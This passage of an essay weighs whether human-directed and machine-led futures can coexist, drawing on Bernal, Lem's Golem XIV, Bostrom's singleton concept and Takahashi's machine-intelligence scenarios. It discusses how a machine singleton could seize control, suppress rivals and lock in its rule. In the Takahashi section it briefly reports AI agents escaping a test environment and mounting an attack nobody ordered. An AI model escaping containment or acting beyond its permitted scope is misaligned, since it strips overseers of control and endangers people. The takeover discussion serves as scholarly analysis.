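The crystallographer J. D. Bernal considered such a division in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He expected that people could one day live in space and replace most of their bodies with machinery, and he asked whether they would want to. He saw three possible outcomes:

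- People might lose interest in progress. If psychologists learned how to satisfy ordinary desires completely, humanity might settle into a permanent golden age of eating, friendship, lovemaking and dancing.
- Freedom from inner conflict might instead make people better thinkers, who would go on to transform themselves and the universe.
- Humanity might split into two lineages, one living a full human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it".

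Bernal called the split the most unexpected outcome but not necessarily the least likely.

Bernal's mechanised people differ somewhat from the artificial minds of a machine-led future because they begin as human beings. But he thought that in space they would find it more and more useful to contain no organic material, and that their minds might merge. Whether they would still be human is an open question, as it is for people who upload their minds to computers.

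### How humanity might split without deciding to

Earlier aristocracies never became a separate kind of people. Bernal thought this was because they differed from everyone else only superficially, so others could copy them. Scientists who altered their own bodies would be much harder to copy. He guessed that they and like-minded people would make up about a tenth of the world's population. The rest, enjoying peace and plenty, might leave them alone, and would notice what had happened only when it was too late to act.

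Bernal also described two ties between the groups. Science needed recruits and technical help from the rest of society, and scientists felt loyal to humanity and would have been shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both ties to weaken as scientific institutions became rich and independent. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Machines that can do research would reduce science's need for people much faster than Bernal expected.

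Bernal was not sure the Earth had room for both the mechanised people and the old humanity. The mechanised people might feel obliged to reduce the others' numbers "in self-defense". Settling space offered a "very convenient solution", because the old humanity could then keep the Earth. But he thought the Earth might become a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that the people in it did not know anyone was studying them.

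The people in this zoo would live human lives, but their keepers would have the final say, so their future would not be human-directed. Bernal's division would therefore preserve two ways of life without necessarily producing both futures. Both futures would exist only if the people on Earth could refuse what the keepers wanted.

### The crossroads in Golem XIV

In Stanisław Lem's fiction, a computer called Golem XIV gives a bleaker account of humanity's options. It is far more intelligent than people, lectures them, and eventually leaves their world, as Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* explains. Its first lecture dates from 1973, according to Telltale Books' *Golem's Inaugural Lecture*, and appears in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*.

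Near the end of the lecture, Golem describes a traveller who finds a sign at a crossroads. If he turns left he will lose his head, if he turns right he will perish, and he can't go back. On the left-hand road, people accept the discoveries of a higher intelligence without being able to understand them, and become like children who never grow up. On the other road they raise their own intelligence, but the human brain can't be improved enough, so they have to give up their bodies, and with them their human nature. They could also stay at the crossroads, but Golem says they would stagnate and feel like prisoners, because they would know what lay beyond their limits.

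Golem expects people to give up natural humanity gradually, without ever making a single decision to do so. In a note on the book, Lem says that he shares many of Golem's opinions about how humans arose, but that he never advocated abandoning the human being and that nobody could seriously propose it. The philosopher Mariusz Wojewoda (2025) values the book for its questions about people and machines and thinks it matters little whether its forecast was realistic.

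Humanity can divide and take several roads at once, unlike the fable's lone traveller. Some people could become wards of a machine, while others give up their bodies and others stay as they are.

Golem's remark about prisoners is still a problem for Bernal, whose zoo works only because its inhabitants don't know they are in one. If they could watch their mechanised cousins exploring the galaxy, many might want to leave, and each generation would have to decide again whether to stay human.

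However, people can know what they are refusing and still be content. The Amish of North America live among neighbours with cars and computers, restrict their own use of them, and have roughly doubled in number every 20 years. But they do not make the laws they live under. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and it could have ruled the other way. A human society beside a far more powerful machine-led one might be just as content, but still depend on the other society's decisions.

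### Room to diverge

The physicist Freeman Dyson looked back at Bernal's book in a 1972 lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*. According to Foresight Institute's *Freeman Dyson on New Species of Humans*, he later came to think that genetic change would inevitably split humans into different groups, and that letting this happen without restraint would be disastrous. He wanted people to spread to other worlds because "one planet is not enough" to explore all the minds and bodies the human genome might produce.

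The essayist J. N. Nielsen (not the Nielsen who wrote about differential technological development) made a more general argument on the website Centauri Dreams in 2015. In his view, the limits of life on a single planet force civilisations to become alike. When technology removes those limits, people are no longer forced into the same choices, and they split at each new dilemma. He compares the result to Darwin's finches, which evolved into separate species on separate islands. This is close to universalism, except that Nielsen expects some branches to dwindle. He thinks that after a few generations, people who refuse all enhancement will be "an increasingly small proportion of the population".

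Bernal thought that mechanised people would have the advantage in space, because human bodies need oxygen, water and food. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes how Bernal imagined people living there in hollow globes, each about ten miles across and home to 20,000 or 30,000 inhabitants. He expected the globes to develop very differently but also to compete for sunlight and for material from asteroids, until the pressure drove some of them out of the solar system.

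If there were many settlements, both futures would be more likely to occur somewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 settlements independently has a 95% chance of becoming machine-led. There is still a 64% chance that at least one stays human-directed.

Even if both futures exist side by side at first, they might not continue to. If each human-directed settlement has a 0.1% chance per year of handing over control permanently, only about one in 20 will still be human-directed after 3,000 years. But if each also founds another human-directed settlement more often than once in a thousand years, their number will tend to grow. The human-directed branch could then last indefinitely, even if every settlement eventually handed over control. This is probably the best case for universalism, but it requires that new places to settle keep becoming available and that settlers want to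 live the way their parents did.

### What 2% and 3% growth would do

Even a peaceful division could become very unequal. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of the faster lineage's resources to the slower one's is (1.03 / 1.02)<sup>*t*</sup>. After 100 years the faster lineage has 2.7 times as much as the slower one. After 500 years it has about 131 times as much, or over 99% of the total.

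The slower lineage can still survive despite that result. If nothing limits growth, it will have grown to about 20,000 times its original size. It is in danger only if the two lineages need the same resources, or if the larger one can take what it wants. The table below shows how the outcome changes with the arrangements between them.

| Arrangement | Faster lineage compared with slower after 500 years | Slower lineage compared with its own start |
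|---|---|---|
| Separate resources without limit | 131 times as large | About 20,000 times as large |
| One fixed stock of resources, divided by competition | 131 times as large | Has lost about 98.5% |
| Separate territories, each able to support a million times the starting size | 50 times as large, falling to equal after about 700 years | About 20,000 times as large, rising to a million |
| A treaty that guarantees the slower lineage a tenth of the total | 9 times as large | About 220,000 times as large |
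| The slower lineage adopts the faster one's methods after 100 years | 2.7 times as large | About 990,000 times as large |

Unlimited growth is the least realistic of these assumptions. Bernal pointed out that only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A lineage that already used all the Earth's sunlight and kept growing at 3% a year would need the Sun's entire output about 725 years later. If each lineage had its own territory, the slower-growing one would catch up once both territories were full.

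Going to other stars would not sustain this growth rate for long either. No lineage can expand faster than light, so the space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A lineage that had expanded at light speed for 1,000 years could reach only a third more space in the next hundred, while 3% annual growth would require 19 times the resources. Once the speed of expansion limited growth, what each lineage held would depend mainly on where it started and how fast it spread.

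A treaty could also help, and it seems to require little sacrifice. In the example, the slower lineage's share falls to a tenth after about 225 years. From then on, the faster lineage would have to give up only about 0.1% of its resources each year to keep that share at a tenth. Leaving the Earth alone would require giving up even less, since the Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy, although anyone who built collectors around the Sun would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

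The weaker side could enforce the treaty by threatening reprisals while the two were nearly equal, but after 500 years it would depend on the other side's goodwill, much as people without wages or bargaining power would depend on whoever paid their income. It would still have its territory, but not the final say over what happened there. So the terms of any division would need to be in place early, and the stronger side would need a lasting reason of its own to keep them.

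The slower lineage might instead copy what made the other one grow. It could copy better engines or medicines and still be directed by people. But if the faster lineage was ahead because its machines made decisions without waiting for people, people in the slower one would have to accept slower growth or give up human direction.

A one-point gap is also an assumption. Machines might run a society badly, or a human-directed society with excellent tools might grow faster than a machine-led one. The same arithmetic would then apply with the sides reversed, and machine-led societies would need the protection.

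### When one branch closes the others

A singleton could prevent the two futures from existing side by side, or end their coexistence. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which would control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could have the same effect without a central institution.

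Bostrom explains that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing different aims. It still could not contain both futures, because humans and machines can't both have the final say within its reach. Suppose a world republic lets machines govern one province. If the republic can take back control, the province is a trial inside a human-directed world. If it can't, the province is beyond its power, and the republic is no longer a singleton. The same reasoning applies to a machine singleton that set the Earth aside for humans.

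A singleton could come about peacefully, if nations agreed they needed one to stop arms races or a wasteful race to colonise space. It could also begin with a technological breakthrough, if the winner of an AI race shut down its rivals. The winner would then have to prevent opposition from within. Bostrom thinks that with good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might become "perpetually stable", which would be a lock-in.

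A singleton that governed badly would have no competitor to overtake it. Its citizens would have nowhere to emigrate to, and reformers could not point to a better-run country. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies within its borders for that reason, but a bad one would have little incentive to do so.

A machine singleton might be harder to dislodge than a human one, because it might be able to copy its goals exactly into each replacement, while human rulers die and their heirs may want something else. A human singleton could try to make its decisions permanent through a constitution. A world republic might forbid machine rule this way, but future citizens would have to keep enforcing the ban. They would also run the risk Hanson sees in any world government strong enough to prevent irreversible change.

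In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is real, but we can't use it to predict whether a singleton will form, because every state so far has had a rival or an outside world.

He allows an exception for distance. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, and the universe could hold many singletons too far apart to affect one another. People who wanted to preserve a different future could therefore try to leave before a singleton formed, but a head start may not protect them. If their ship travelled at 10% of the speed of light and pursuers left a century later at 11%, the pursuers would catch it after another 1,000 years. The colonists would be permanently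 safe only if the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach, or if nobody had a good enough reason to follow.

### Takahashi's four scenarios

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN tries to work out what would determine whether one machine dominates or many coexist. The paper is a translation of one he published in Japanese in 2018. Each of its four scenarios has consequences for human-directed societies, although the paper does not discuss such societies directly.

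| Scenario | What happens | Consequence for the two futures |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One superintelligence improves until it has an answer to every possible move by its opponents | A machine-led future, with no independent human one within its reach |
| Multipolar | A machine could get that far, but treaties, politics or rival machines prevent it | Both can exist while the balance holds |
| Ecosystem | Machines reach their limits before any can dominate, and many of them depend on one another | Both may exist, but people rely on a network they can't switch off |
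| Upper-bound | Machines stay below human level and can't act without human instructions | No machine-led future |

Six constraints determine which scenario comes about:

1. **Autonomy.** Engineers may be unable to build, at a realistic cost, a machine that copes with unfamiliar situations on its own.
2. **Self-improvement.** A machine may be unable to design a better version of itself. The task is easier if its design consists of modules that it can improve one at a time.
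3. **Energy.** At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Takahashi puts the energy of a modern computer's switch at about 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, roughly 3,500 times the minimum. Physics therefore leaves room for an ordinary device that computes as much as a human brain, but conventional computers far beyond that level would need a great deal of energy.
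4. **Hardware.** To run on better hardware, a machine may have to test new physical effects, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is.
5. **Relative advantage.** To dominate its rivals, a machine has to predict what they will do, and this quickly becomes harder as it looks further ahead. If each extra step doubles the work, a machine with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rivals can see only about ten steps further.
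6. **Locality.** Signals can't travel faster than light. A single mind with parts on Earth and Mars would need at least three minutes to pass a thought from one planet to the other.

The upper-bound scenario follows if machines never overcome the limits on autonomy. Takahashi allows one exception, in which people can't design a machine as capable as themselves but can design one that improves itself. The upper-bound scenario looks much less likely now than in 2018. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 carried out a long attack that nobody had told them to make, though this does not mean that they could run a civilisation.

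A singleton is the most demanding scenario, because one machine would have to overcome or avoid all six constraints. The speed of light seems to be the hardest to overcome. Sending a question to even the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years, so a singleton that spanned several stars would have to leave local decisions to copies of itself. Takahashi notes that theorems about computer networks also limit how quickly separate copies can be sure they agree. Distance therefore helps the two futures coexist, because it makes control harder as well as making escape easier.

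### Outcomes fixed by chance

Takahashi assumes that every technology physics permits will be realised if people invest enough resources in it, which is an even bolder claim than Bostrom's completion conjecture. He also assumes that somebody will build the profitable ones, that inventions eventually spread to others, and that differences in power are temporary. In the example of the two growth rates, by contrast, the gap kept widening. The slower side can catch up only if it is able and willing to copy the faster one.

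But Takahashi adds that chance can interfere before the difference evens out. Suppose a lucky discovery puts one group ahead, and its rivals need two years to catch up. If the group needs three years to turn its lead into lasting dominance, the lead disappears, but if it needs only one, the result is permanent. He calls this a "frozen accident". If a different group had made the discovery, a different society might have become permanent, even with the same technology available.

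As with a forbidden technology, a small yearly chance of such an accident would add up unless it fell fast enough. It could fall as settlements moved further apart, so the early centuries, when everyone still lived close together, would probably be the most dangerous.

An accident of this kind could also stop most viable branches from beginning. Suppose people could build ten kinds of self-sustaining society with the same set of technologies, but one gains control by a frozen accident and stops the other nine from starting. That society might still develop all of the technologies. Every capability would then arrive, as Takahashi's assumption and the completion conjecture both predict, but the other nine societies would never exist.

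Which kind of singleton comes first matters even if, as a universalist can answer, no singleton lasts for ever and the other societies get their turn after it falls. After a human singleton fell, survivors could still build machines and put them in charge. If a machine singleton fell after humanity had died out, nobody would be left to begin a human-directed future, unless other machines decided to bring people back.
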